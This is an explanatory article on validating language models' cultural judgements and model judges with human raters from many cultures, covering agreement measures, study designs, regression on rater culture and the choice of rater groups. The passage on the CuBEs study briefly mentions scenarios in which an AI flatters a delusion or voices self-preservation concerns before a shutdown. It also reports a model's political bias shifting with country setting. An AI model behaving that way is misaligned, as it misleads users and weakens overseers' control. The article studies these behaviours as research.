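# Validating language models' cultural judgements with human raters from many backgrounds

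## What is validated, and how agreement is measured

Developers use language models to write emails, stories and advice for people in many countries, and to judge whether a reply is polite, an image is offensive, or a story is true to life in a given culture. Validating these judgements means comparing them with those of people from the cultures concerned. In an invented example, an employee asks a model to draft a message to the head of the department, and the model writes, "Hi Ms. Han, I need two more days for the sales report. Can you confirm by noon? Thanks!" Many readers in the United States would probably find this clear and friendly, but many in South Korea would probably find it abrupt, because emails to superiors there often open with a seasonal greeting or a remark on the weather, as Oh, Cha and colleagues note in *Culture is Everywhere* (2025).

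### Producing text and judging it

The email's greeting, length and noon deadline imply a cultural judgement about how people address a superior, though the model that wrote it never stated one. A second model might receive the email with the question "How appropriate is this for a superior in South Korea, from 1 to 5?" and return a 2. This second model is a model judge, which many papers call LLM-as-a-judge. The email and its prompt together are an item, and a person who scores it is a rater (or annotator). People check the writing model by rating what it writes, and they check the model judge by rating the same items and comparing their scores with the judge's.

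*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as both writers and judges in Igbo, a language that roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak. A native-speaking linguist scored 1,415 short explanations of Igbo customs written by eight models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the explanations from seven of them, which gave 1,238 pairs of scores to compare. Gemini's scores agreed closely with the linguist's on the quality of the language (a weighted kappa of 0.83, a statistic defined below) and hardly at all on whether the cultural content was true (below 0.12). An unreliable judge can do more harm than an unreliable writer, because its scores are used in leaderboards and in training later models.

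### Questions of fact and questions of evaluation

A knowledgeable person can settle some cultural questions, such as whether families eat a certain dish at a certain festival, or what an Igbo family reads into a kola nut that breaks into five lobes. If two raters differ on such a question, one of them is usually mistaken, or the question is bad. Uzor and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark that asked for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. Factual questions can also have several right answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, model judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. However, individual model judges rejected 25–29% of the valid alternative answers, compared with about 5% of the answers that raters had simply marked correct.

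No expert can look up whether the email to Ms. Han is rude. If 100 South Korean office workers read it and 70 call it rude, the answer for that group is the 70-to-30 split. A model judge that returns only "rude" matches the majority but leaves out the other 30 workers' judgements.

Raters can agree on one of these two sorts of question and disagree on the other, even for the same item. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed the same images to raters from the United States and mainland China, and asked how American or Chinese each image was and how they would answer an evaluative prompt about it. The two groups gave nearly the same answers to the first question, but their average answers to the second had a correlation of −0.12, so recognising the content did not lead them to the same evaluation. Some annotation schemes now include this distinction. Under the guidelines in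 *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025), a study of question answering in several languages, annotators label two answers a contradiction only if they cannot both hold in different places or cultures.

### The usual procedure

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the standard way of validating a model judge. With the step that follows a successful check, it runs as follows:

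1. Researchers choose a set of items, the validation sample.
2. Several people rate each item, and the researchers combine their ratings into one "gold label", for instance by majority vote.
3. The model judge rates the same items.
4. The researchers compute the agreement between the judge's ratings and the gold labels.
5. If agreement is high enough, the model judge rates all the remaining items without human raters.

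Such a study has N items and, for each item, K raters from each rater group. A rater group is a set of raters who share a cultural background.

In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) applied the procedure to explanations of cultural norms. Ten models each wrote 1,000 explanations for each of four benchmarks, 40,000 in all, and GPT-5 graded them. Three trained annotators rated 400 responses, with fair to good agreement among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.65 and 0.79). GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, and the paper concludes that the judge was "a reliable proxy for human evaluation" at large scale. One of the benchmarks covers 145 countries, but the paper does not give the annotators' cultural backgrounds, so we know that GPT-5 agrees with these three people but not whether it agrees with people in the countries concerned.

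The last step assumes that the model judge errs on the unrated items as often, and in the same direction, as it did on the rated ones. Random sampling makes this plausible for other items of the same kind, but not for a group with no raters, because nobody has measured the judge's errors against that group's judgements. The raters must also represent the people whose judgement matters, which is difficult when one native speaker per country checks the judge, as in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026).

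### Five measures of agreement

Suppose that one person and one model judge each label 100 replies acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Human: acceptable | Human: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge: acceptable | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Model judge: unacceptable | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, here 60 + 20 out of 100, or 80%. It doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance. A model that labelled every reply "acceptable" would still agree with this person 65% of the time.

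Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement, here 0.80, and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "acceptable". The model judge uses that label 75% of the time and the person 65%. By chance, both would say acceptable on 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75% of items and both unacceptable on 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75%, so p_e is 0.575. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53, which means the pair achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. This judge would fail by either standard, despite agreeing with the person on 80% of items.

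Kappa falls when one label dominates, even if raw agreement stays the same. If both raters called 88 of the 100 replies acceptable and still matched on 80, kappa would drop to about 0.05. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the 15 and the 5 in the table were swapped, it would stay at 0.53, but the judge would be stricter than the person instead of more lenient. The direction affects any total based on the judge's labels. In the table, the judge labels 75% of replies acceptable, while the person labels 65% acceptable. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models reason about cultural norms, reports both agreement and the direction of errors. One of its two judges matched human labels 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72, but was the stricter rater in 86.7% of the disagreements. It labelled 48.6% of responses as aligned with the documented norm, compared with 59.0%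 for the annotators. For ordered scales, researchers often use weighted kappa, which gives small disagreements less weight than large ones.

The general form of Krippendorff's alpha, given in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories as well as scales. In the table, D_o is 0.20. Of all 200 labels, 140 are "acceptable", so two labels drawn at random differ with a probability of about 0.42. This is D_e, and alpha is again about 0.53. Alpha cannot show who disagrees with whom. For example, two groups of five raters might agree completely within each group but give opposite labels on every item, with each group saying "acceptable" half the time. Pooled agreement, one figure computed over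 all rater groups together, would then give an alpha of about −0.11, close to what ten people would produce by guessing.

Intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. ICC(A,1) measures the absolute agreement of single raters, and its total variance includes differences between strict and lenient raters as well as leftover error. Other versions leave out the differences in strictness, so an ICC is hard to interpret if the version isn't named. ICC also falls when the items differ little. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had members of five African communities score AI-generated stories, and ICC(A,1) ranged from 0.81 for Hausa raters to 0.33 for Xichangana raters. The Xichangana figure was low even though those raters broadly agreed that the stories were culturally inadequate, because their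 scores were so close together that small differences made up most of the variance.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores constant differences between them, so a judge that always scores one point higher than the human has a correlation of 1 but never agrees with the human. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tests models as graders of factual answers, computes the correlation first and then kappa.

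The choice of measure barely matters for the table above, where ICC(A,1) is 0.53 and Pearson correlation is 0.54. With graded scores, the measures can differ widely. When Gemini rated how well the Igbo explanations fitted their situation, on a scale from 0 to 2, its rank correlation with the linguist was 0.88, but weighted kappa was 0.26 and the scores matched exactly on only 22% of items. Gemini put the explanations in nearly the same order as the linguist but scored them 0.79 points higher on average. Such a judge might be acceptable for ranking models, but not for finding out how many replies were good enough. Because they had only one human rater, Uzor and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from the model's leniency and how much from the linguist's severity.

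These figures are easier to interpret alongside the agreement between humans. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond to users who disagree with them. Its model judge reached a kappa of only 0.52 with an expert on whether a model had kept or changed its claim, but two human experts reached only 0.54 with each other. The judge's low kappa mostly reflected the difficulty of the distinction, so a better judge could not have raised it much.

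### Crossed and nested designs

Comparing cultures also requires knowing whether the groups rated the same things, which none of the formulas shows. In a crossed design, raters from every group rate the same items. Lee and colleagues used this design, with five American and five Chinese raters for the same 626 items, so a difference between the groups cannot come from one group having received harder images.

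In a nested design, each group rates its own items. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) used a model to write 31 short scenarios for each of 12 countries, 372 in all, aiming for realistic local situations. Five raters from each country judged whether the AI in their own country's scenarios showed a risky behaviour, such as flattering a delusion. Weighted kappa among raters of the same country ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. French raters may disagree more about such behaviour, or the French scenarios may have been more ambiguous, and a nested design cannot separate these explanations. A crossed design, in which every group rates every item, can separate them. It requires more ratings, though, and a scenario that is ordinary in Nigeria may puzzle raters in France. Adding a few shared items to a nested study would at least allow some direct comparison between groups.

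### When disagreement is information

Validation usually treats disagreement among raters as noise and removes it by majority vote. Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement. Raters may interpret an item differently, they may make careless mistakes, or they may find both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" reasonable but differ in which they choose because the form allows only one answer. Only the careless mistakes are error in the ordinary sense. The distinction affects which model a team picks as its judge. In the researchers' test of five commercial models on toxic comments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

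In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations from raters in the United States and India. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly even. With the usual three raters, an evenly divided item has a one in four chance of a unanimous verdict, which would hide the disagreement. But some of the variation came from raters being inconsistent. Of the nineteen people who rated in two rounds four months apart, eleven contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues leave open how to tell good disagreement from bad.

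Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, provides a partial test of whether a group shares a set of answers. It takes the group's answers to many questions, computes how closely each pair of people agrees, and checks whether one common pattern accounts for most of that agreement. A common threshold is that the first eigenvalue of the agreement matrix (the strength of its main pattern) must be at least three times the second. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (2026) applies this threshold to food preferences. If the group passes, the method estimates its shared answers, giving more weight to people who agree with the rest. If it fails, there is little support for using a single gold label for that group.

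*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used the theory to compare ten language models with people in ten countries on the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs. On corruption, the models' shared answer matched the human one on 80% of questions in the more ethnically diverse countries and 88% in the less diverse ones. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did. Comparing only majority answers would have counted those matches as successes without showing that the models' answers varied less than people's.

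## How differently raters from different cultures judge the same output

If people everywhere judged model outputs alike, researchers could validate a model judge with whichever raters were easiest to recruit. Most published ratings cannot be used to test this, because the teams that collected them did not record where the raters came from. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) followed the citations of well-known safety datasets and searched the main conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and fairness. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight reported both the raters' demographic details, such as age and gender, and their country of birth, residence or nationality.

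### Eight datasets from 2021 to 2025

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains two sets of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in the United States and India judged the 990 conversations in the larger set, DICES-990, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. A separate pool of Americans judged the other 350, so only DICES-990 allows a comparison between countries.

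In D3CODE (2024), about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found some 4,600 short texts, with around 30 ratings per text. For CREHate (2024), about 1,000 people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged 1,580 English posts. PRISM (2024) has raters born in 69 countries, but they scored the safety of their own conversations with a chatbot, so each conversation has only one rater.

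*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. The researchers recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, but did not balance the pool by culture. The raters were born in some 50 countries, but all lived in Britain or the United States.

The remaining three are NLPositionality (2023), on hate speech; CulturalFrames (2025), on stereotypes in generated images; and a 2021 survey in which people in eight countries rated how upsetting they found 66 kinds of harmful content. Saakyan and colleagues call this survey Severity. The chatbots and image generators behind these datasets are older than today's models, so the ratings are a poor measure of how often a current model offends anyone. They are more useful for showing whether people disagree about the same text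 or image, because that depends less on the model.

### Adding culture to a regression

A difference between two countries' average ratings need not come from culture. If one country's raters happen to be younger, or more of them are women, age or gender may explain it. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates several influences on a rating at once. They started from a base model without any group:

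H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

H_ij is the rating that rater i gives item j, with higher numbers for greater harm. β₀ is the average rating. The term u_i is how much stricter or more lenient rater i is than the average rater, and v_j is how much more or less harmful item j seems than the average item. The term ε_ij is the remaining variation, including carelessness and rater i's particular reaction to item j. For yes-or-no ratings, the same terms predict the log-odds of a "harmful" label.

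In D3CODE the average rating is 1.01, on a scale where 0 means completely safe. Suppose a rater is half a point stricter than average and reads a text that is 0.8 points more harmful than average. The regression predicts a rating of 1.01 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.31. If the rater gives a 3, the remaining 0.69 is ε_ij. The regression also estimates how widely each term varies across the dataset. In D3CODE the variance between raters is 0.43, the combined variance for items and their topics is also 0.43, and the leftover variance is 1.11. Differences in how strict raters are and how harmful texts are therefore explain less than half of the variation.

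One model then added terms for ethnicity, age and gender, another added the rater's cultural zone, and a third included both. The zones come from a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from answers to the World Values Survey. It places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. Countries with similar values and history form a zone, so the Philippines belongs to "Latin America". The question of whether such zones are good categories comes up when researchers decide whom to recruit.

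A likelihood-ratio test, corrected for running several tests, then checks whether the larger model's extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would. A second measure is how much the variance between raters shrinks. If everyone in a zone tends to be strict, the zone's term accounts for that shared strictness, so the individual u_i vary less. In D3CODE, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored texts 0.30 points higher than raters in English-speaking countries, and raters in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 points lower. Including these zone differences in the model reduced the variance between raters from 0.43 to 0.41, a drop of 5.2% when calculated from the unrounded values.

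### Results by dataset

The percentages in the table are reductions in the variance between raters. "None" means that adding zones did not significantly improve the fit.

| Dataset | Who rated what | Zones alone | Zones added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Crossed | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| DICES-990 | Crossed | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| Severity | Crossed | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| CREHate | Crossed | None | 1.1% |
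| DIVE | Not balanced by culture | 2.6% | None |
| NLPositionality | 97% of raters from one zone | None | None |
| CulturalFrames | Nested | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| PRISM | One rater per conversation | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Zones improved the fit in six of the eight datasets when the model left out demographics and in six when it included them, but not the same six. In NLPositionality, zones did not improve the fit in either case, as one would expect with almost all raters in one zone. In DIVE, zones helped only when the model left out ethnicity. Its raters all lived in two countries, so their country of birth and their ethnicity probably carried much of the same information. In CREHate, zones helped only after the adjustment for demographics. The difference between its two zones rose from 0.08 to 0.25 in log-odds, which suggests that differences between ethnic groups had masked it.

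CulturalFrames has by far the largest effect, but its raters judged images made for their own country. If the image generator drew more stereotyped pictures for some countries than for others, that difference would appear in the regression as a difference between raters. PRISM has a similar problem, because people in different countries talked to the chatbot about different things. The crossed datasets give cleaner evidence, and in all four of them zones improved the fit beyond demographics. The average reduction in these four is 3.9%, compared with 4.6% over all eight, so the effect does not depend on the doubtful cases.

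Demographics alone did about as well as zones, with an average reduction of 5.3%. The two can also interact. In D3CODE, women's ratings averaged 0.03 points higher than men's in a statistical model that left out culture. With separate gender effects for each zone, women rated texts 0.26 points higher than men in English-speaking countries and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Analysing the international pool only by gender would have hidden both differences. None of the other datasets showed such an interaction, but they may have been unable to detect it, since D3CODE is the largest and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone.

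### Scoring culturally sensitive items

A zone's average strictness does not identify the items on which its raters disagree with everyone else. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would find it unsafe, so that leaving out that group would turn an "unsafe" label into a "safe" one. To have enough raters per item, they replaced the zones with the map's four quadrants: secular or traditional, combined with survival or self-expression. They scored each item as follows:

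1. Count the raters in each quadrant and how many of them called the item harmful. On graded scales, any rating above "completely safe" generally counts as harmful.
2. Drop a quadrant for this item if it has fewer than three votes, or if all its raters share one gender, age group or ethnicity. (They waived the ethnicity condition where a dataset could not meet it.)
3. For each remaining quadrant, estimate the probability H that more than half of its people would call the item harmful. The calculation treats every possible share from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand and then updates on the votes. With k harmful votes out of n, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and H is the part of it above one half.
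4. Multiply the quadrant's H by (1 − H) for every other remaining quadrant. The product, S, is the probability that this quadrant alone finds the item harmful.
5. Label the item culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

One example is an angry post in D3CODE asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of the 8 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant called it harmful, but all 5 from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. For the 5 out of 5, H is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984. For the 0 out of 8, H is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. A validation using only the secular group would have recorded unanimous agreement that the post was harmless.

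Traditional raters are not always stricter. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant objected to a post that praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality, compared with 1 of 5 from the secular, survival quadrant.

In most datasets, close to 10% of items were culturally sensitive. The average share fell to about 3% when S had to exceed 0.7.

| Dataset | Items with enough votes | Sensitive at S > 0.5 | Sensitive at S > 0.7 |
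|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| D3CODE | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% |

The NLPositionality figure is a single item out of nine and can be ignored. The other figures depend on the choice of material. People wrote the DICES conversations to provoke unsafe replies, and Rastogi and colleagues chose images for DIVE on which trained safety raters had disagreed. A sample of everyday emails and recipes would probably contain fewer sensitive items. However, the definition leaves out items that two quadrants find harmful and two do not, and a validation could miss those too.

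With a rule of three votes per quadrant, chance can also affect which items count as sensitive. If two of three raters in one quadrant and none of three in another call an item harmful, S is 0.64 and the item counts. One more harmful vote in the second quadrant lowers S to 0.47, and the item no longer counts. If opinion on an item were evenly divided in both quadrants, culture would make no difference, yet three raters from each would still produce a "culturally sensitive" item 22% of the time. With a threshold of 0.7, only a split of three to none would pass, which would happen 3% of the time. Some of the 10% is therefore probably noise. Shuffling the quadrant labels among the raters and recomputing the rate would show how much.

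Chance is unlikely to explain most of the DICES result, because it would produce similar counts for the two countries. Instead, 107 conversations drew objections only from Indian raters and 23 only from American raters. Part of this imbalance may arise because Indian raters are stricter in general, but an American pool would not reveal that difference either.

### Individuals differ more than cultures

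Zones account for only about 5% of the variance between raters, which is a serious objection to organising a validation around them. In D3CODE, the strictest zone is 0.49 points stricter than the most lenient one, but two people picked at random from the same zone differ in general strictness by about 0.72 points on average. A person's zone is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate.

In DIVE, the probability that a Black rater would give an image a higher score for personal harm than a White rater was only 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed two datasets of offensive language and found that no single characteristic of the raters remained a predictor of their ratings, but features of the text, such as ethnic slurs, did. Combinations of characteristics could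 still matter. The gap between age groups widened towards the political extremes and changed direction between conservatives and liberals.

If a team with a fixed budget wants to find out how people in five other countries judge a model's output, it should recruit ten raters in each of them rather than fifty more at home. A larger pool from one country averages out the differences between strict and lenient individuals, but it doesn't show how other countries differ. With 100 raters from one zone in D3CODE, chance differences in strictness would move the group's average by only about 0.06 points. The gap of 0.49 between zones would remain however many people the team recruited from a single zone.

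The 5% figure also measures only general strictness. In the regression, a zone's term raises or lowers all of its ratings by the same amount. If one zone objected to jokes about religion and another objected equally often to jokes about the army, their average ratings could be identical. Both zone terms would then be zero, and the disagreement would end up in ε_ij. In CREHate, for example, zones alone did not improve the fit, but 11% of the posts still counted as culturally sensitive, presumably not all of them by chance.

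In DICES, zones account for only 7.6% of the variance between raters, but validation with raters from one country could still miss many conversations that raters from another find unsafe. By the estimates of Saakyan and colleagues, most Indian raters would find 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, including 107 to which only the Indian raters objected. Validation with only American raters would therefore have passed as safe at least 48% of the conversations that the Indian group found unsafe. The 13.1% in the table is lower because it is a share of all the conversations, most of which neither group found unsafe. Validation with only Indian raters would have missed at least 23 (18%) of the 127 conversations that most Americans found unsafe.

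Telling a team's local raters to be stricter would reduce the harm they miss but also make them overrate other content even more, because outsiders do not always err in the same direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from members of the community a text was about with ratings from people outside it. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did. The paper uses the term "missed harm" for cases where outsiders overlook something the community finds harmful. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those communities did.

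Even for content about one community, the average difference between insiders' and outsiders' ratings does not predict how the two groups will differ on a particular item. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Among the American raters, 70% of the 23 Black participants and 36% of the 25 White participants called it unsafe. The outsiders were more lenient here, although in *ModelCitizens* they were on average stricter about content about Black people. All these raters lived in the same country, so a study that recruited by country alone could have found the conversation safe or unsafe, depending on who signed up.

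### Twelve countries and 372 scenarios

In CuBEs (2026), Ayad and colleagues had five people in each of 12 countries judge an AI's behaviour in scenarios set in their own country. The 60 raters gave 1,860 labels on 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether raising practical concerns before a shutdown is self-preservation or sensible planning, and whether helping with a practical task endorses the belief behind it. In a scenario for the Philippines, an AI rejected *usog*, a folk explanation of illness, but agreed to help keep a log for the doctor. Raters answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether the AI showed the behaviour in question, and each answer came with a prewritten reason.

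The majority label was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. Eight questions drew all three labels. For instance, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotyping than those elsewhere. The paper concludes that "identical behavioral framings are interpreted differently across cultures".

But the framings differed, since each country had its own share of the 372 scenarios, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the AI in the Pakistani scenarios relied more on stereotypes than the AI in the German ones, Pakistani raters would look stricter even if both groups had the same standards. This is plausible because changing the country can evidently change what a model writes. In the same paper, Ayad and colleagues tested models in simulated conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias with no country specified and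 1.2 with Egypt as the setting.

Unanimity among 12 countries is also hard to reach. Each question had about three scenarios per country, so each country's majority label came from roughly 14 or 15 answers. If people everywhere shared the same view, and a sample of five gave the usual label 90% of the time, all 12 countries would give that label on only 28% of questions, or about three of the 11. Only one question was unanimous, which is fewer than three, but this is much weaker evidence of cultural difference than it first appears.

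The study also compared four model judges with the majority label in each country. The models agreed with people most in the countries where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Ayad and colleagues suggest that differing views within a country may account for part of the models' disagreement with the majority label, so the results are not a clear ranking of how well the models understand each culture.

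Even a perfect judge of a country's views can appear wrong when people in that country disagree. Suppose the judge always returns the view most people hold, on a question with two possible answers. If 90% of the population holds that view, a majority of five raters will match it 99% of the time. If 60% holds it, the majority will match it only 68% of the time, and the judge will appear wrong the other 32%. Clearer scenarios would also raise a model's apparent accuracy, since they would make it easier for people to agree with each other and for the model to agree with them.

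Some of the differences between countries in how much their raters agree with one another may nevertheless be real. Aroyo and colleagues studied Indian and American raters who judged conversations from the same DICES set of 990, and measured how far apart two raters' answers were on the same conversation. The average distance was 0.064 between Indian raters and 0.030 between American raters, and the Indian figure was also higher within each of the two recruitment pools. A model judge checked against a handful of people from each country would therefore tend to look worse in India, even if it captured both countries' views equally well.

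## Deciding which groups the raters must come from

In DICES, no number of American raters could have replaced the Indian ones. A team therefore has to decide which groups it needs before it looks for raters. The choice depends on who will use the model, whom its outputs affect, and what the team wants to claim.

### From a claim to a list of groups

Suppose a company wants to sell its email assistant to offices in South Korea. It could choose its rater groups as follows:

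1. List the people who will use the model. Here they are office workers in South Korea, including foreign staff.
2. List the people whom the outputs describe or affect. Here they are the recipients, such as Ms. Han.
3. Write the claim as a sentence that names the people whose judgement it reports, such as "Managers in South Korea find these emails polite enough from a subordinate." The employee knows whether the email expresses what they meant, but managers know better how it would come across.
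4. Choose recorded facts that identify those people, such as country of residence and job.
5. Write down the groups, and any plan for merging them, before collecting ratings.

The last step prevents a team from picking whichever grouping suits its conclusion. Saakyan and colleagues found that grouping the raters in PRISM by cultural zone helped to predict the ratings, but grouping them by quadrant did not. In CREHate, only grouping by quadrant helped. A team that chose its grouping after seeing the ratings could have reported either that culture mattered or that it didn't.

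The raters a team needs depend on the claim it wants to make about an output. If a minority makes up 5% of a country, a representative sample of 100 people contains about five of its members. If only those five find a joke about the minority offensive, the result supports the claim that most people in the country accept the joke. To claim that the minority accepts it, the team needs a separate group of minority raters, large enough to analyse on its own.

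Advice to migrants usually needs raters from two groups. If a nurse from the Philippines asks how to address the head of a ward in Germany, German hospital staff can check whether the advice matches local practice. Filipino nurses who have moved there can judge whether it is clear and useful.

For some claims, the right raters are people from outside the culture concerned. *Reading between the Lines* (2025) tested whether a model could find the passages in book reviews that foreign readers would struggle with. According to *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the researchers work, fifty people from India, Mexico and the United States marked such passages in 57 reviews of books from Ethiopia, India and the United States. An Indian reader may not notice that "topper", meaning the best student in a class, is puzzling elsewhere.

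When a story is set in one region, raters drawn from the whole country may be too broad a group. *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural errors in model responses, describes a story in which a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Most Bangladeshis could probably spot this error. Knowledge of the snake boats raced at festivals in Kerala, in southern India, is much more local. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, therefore held separate workshops for Kerala and the neighbouring state of Tamil Nadu.

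### What each proxy gets wrong

Teams rarely have a direct record of someone's culture, so they use a recorded fact, such as country of birth, as a cultural proxy. Every proxy puts some people in the wrong group.

| Proxy | Whom it misplaces |
|---|---|
| Nationality | People with several nationalities, and long-settled immigrants without citizenship |
| Country of birth | People who left as small children |
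| Country of residence | Recent arrivals |
| Country of longest residence | People who divided their lives between countries, and emigrants whose knowledge is out of date |
| Language | Speakers of one language who live in very different societies |
| Ethnicity | People of the same ethnicity who grew up in different countries |
| Religion | People who belong to a religion in name only, and believers with different local customs |
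| Self-identification | People who use the same label but mean different things by it |

A rater might have been born in Seoul, moved to Canada at four and gone to work in Germany last year at 30, holding both South Korean and Canadian passports. She would count as South Korean by birth, Canadian by longest residence and German by current residence, and her nationality would depend on which passport she reported. If she finds the email to Ms. Han perfectly polite, a study that groups raters by country of birth will count her opinion as South Korean.

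Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence, because recent immigrants may not have had time to adopt local norms. They also prefer country of birth to nationality, because people with several nationalities may report the one that gets them better-paid work on crowdsourcing platforms.

They tested this ranking with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs how well a statistical model fits against how many terms it uses, with lower values being better. In PRISM, the AIC was 59,505.8 without culture, 59,501.6 with zones based on residence and 59,498.5 with zones based on birth. In DIVE, birth lowered the AIC by 7.5, while nationality raised it by 7.0. In NLPositionality, longest residence did slightly better than current residence, but leaving out culture did better than both.

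These differences are small, so the reasons for the ranking matter more than the tests. The ranking also assumes that the team is interested in the culture that shaped its raters. Current residence is the right criterion for a claim about everyone who lives in Germany, because that group includes a Syrian who arrived last year. For a claim about people who grew up in a country, a team can ask raters directly where they grew up. *Reading between the Lines* asked where they had spent most of their time before turning 18, which would place the woman from Seoul in Canada.

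Choosing raters by language can merge groups that should be separate. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), a critique of culture benchmarks, objects to one that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. Checks on ethnicity can exclude people who belong to the culture. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark of images showing social norms, filtered raters by country and, where applicable, by ethnicity, such as "East Asian" for China. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) checked that each candidate's surname was common in the culture concerned. Such a check could exclude a lifelong Russian with a Georgian surname, or a woman who took her foreign husband's name.

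### Cultural maps and questions about values

Few teams can recruit raters in every country, so many teams group countries by their values. Saakyan and colleagues chose the Inglehart-Welzel map because the survey behind it is repeated worldwide and because its two axes account for over 70% of the differences between countries' answers. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable since the early 1980s. The 2023 map does not include the survey's eighth round, which the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page dates to 2024–2026.

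A map with only two axes leaves out many cultural differences. The Confucian and Orthodox European zones can fall into the same quadrant, although people in those zones may disagree about much of what a model writes. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that the map may stigmatise developing countries. The World Values Survey invites this criticism when it describes the worldwide shift towards secular and self-expression values as "an emancipatory moral progression". A team can use the map to recruit raters from a wider range of cultures without accepting that one corner is better than another.

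The main alternative is the model of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which originally had four dimensions. Power distance is the extent to which less powerful people accept inequality as normal. Individualism is the extent to which people act for themselves rather than as members of a group. "Masculinity" is Hofstede's name for valuing competition and success over care and quality of life, and uncertainty avoidance is how nervous unclear situations make people. Power distance seems relevant to the email to Ms. Han, but the scores come from a survey of IBM employees, and nobody has updated them with comparable international surveys. Minkov (2017) writes in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody has fully replicated it.

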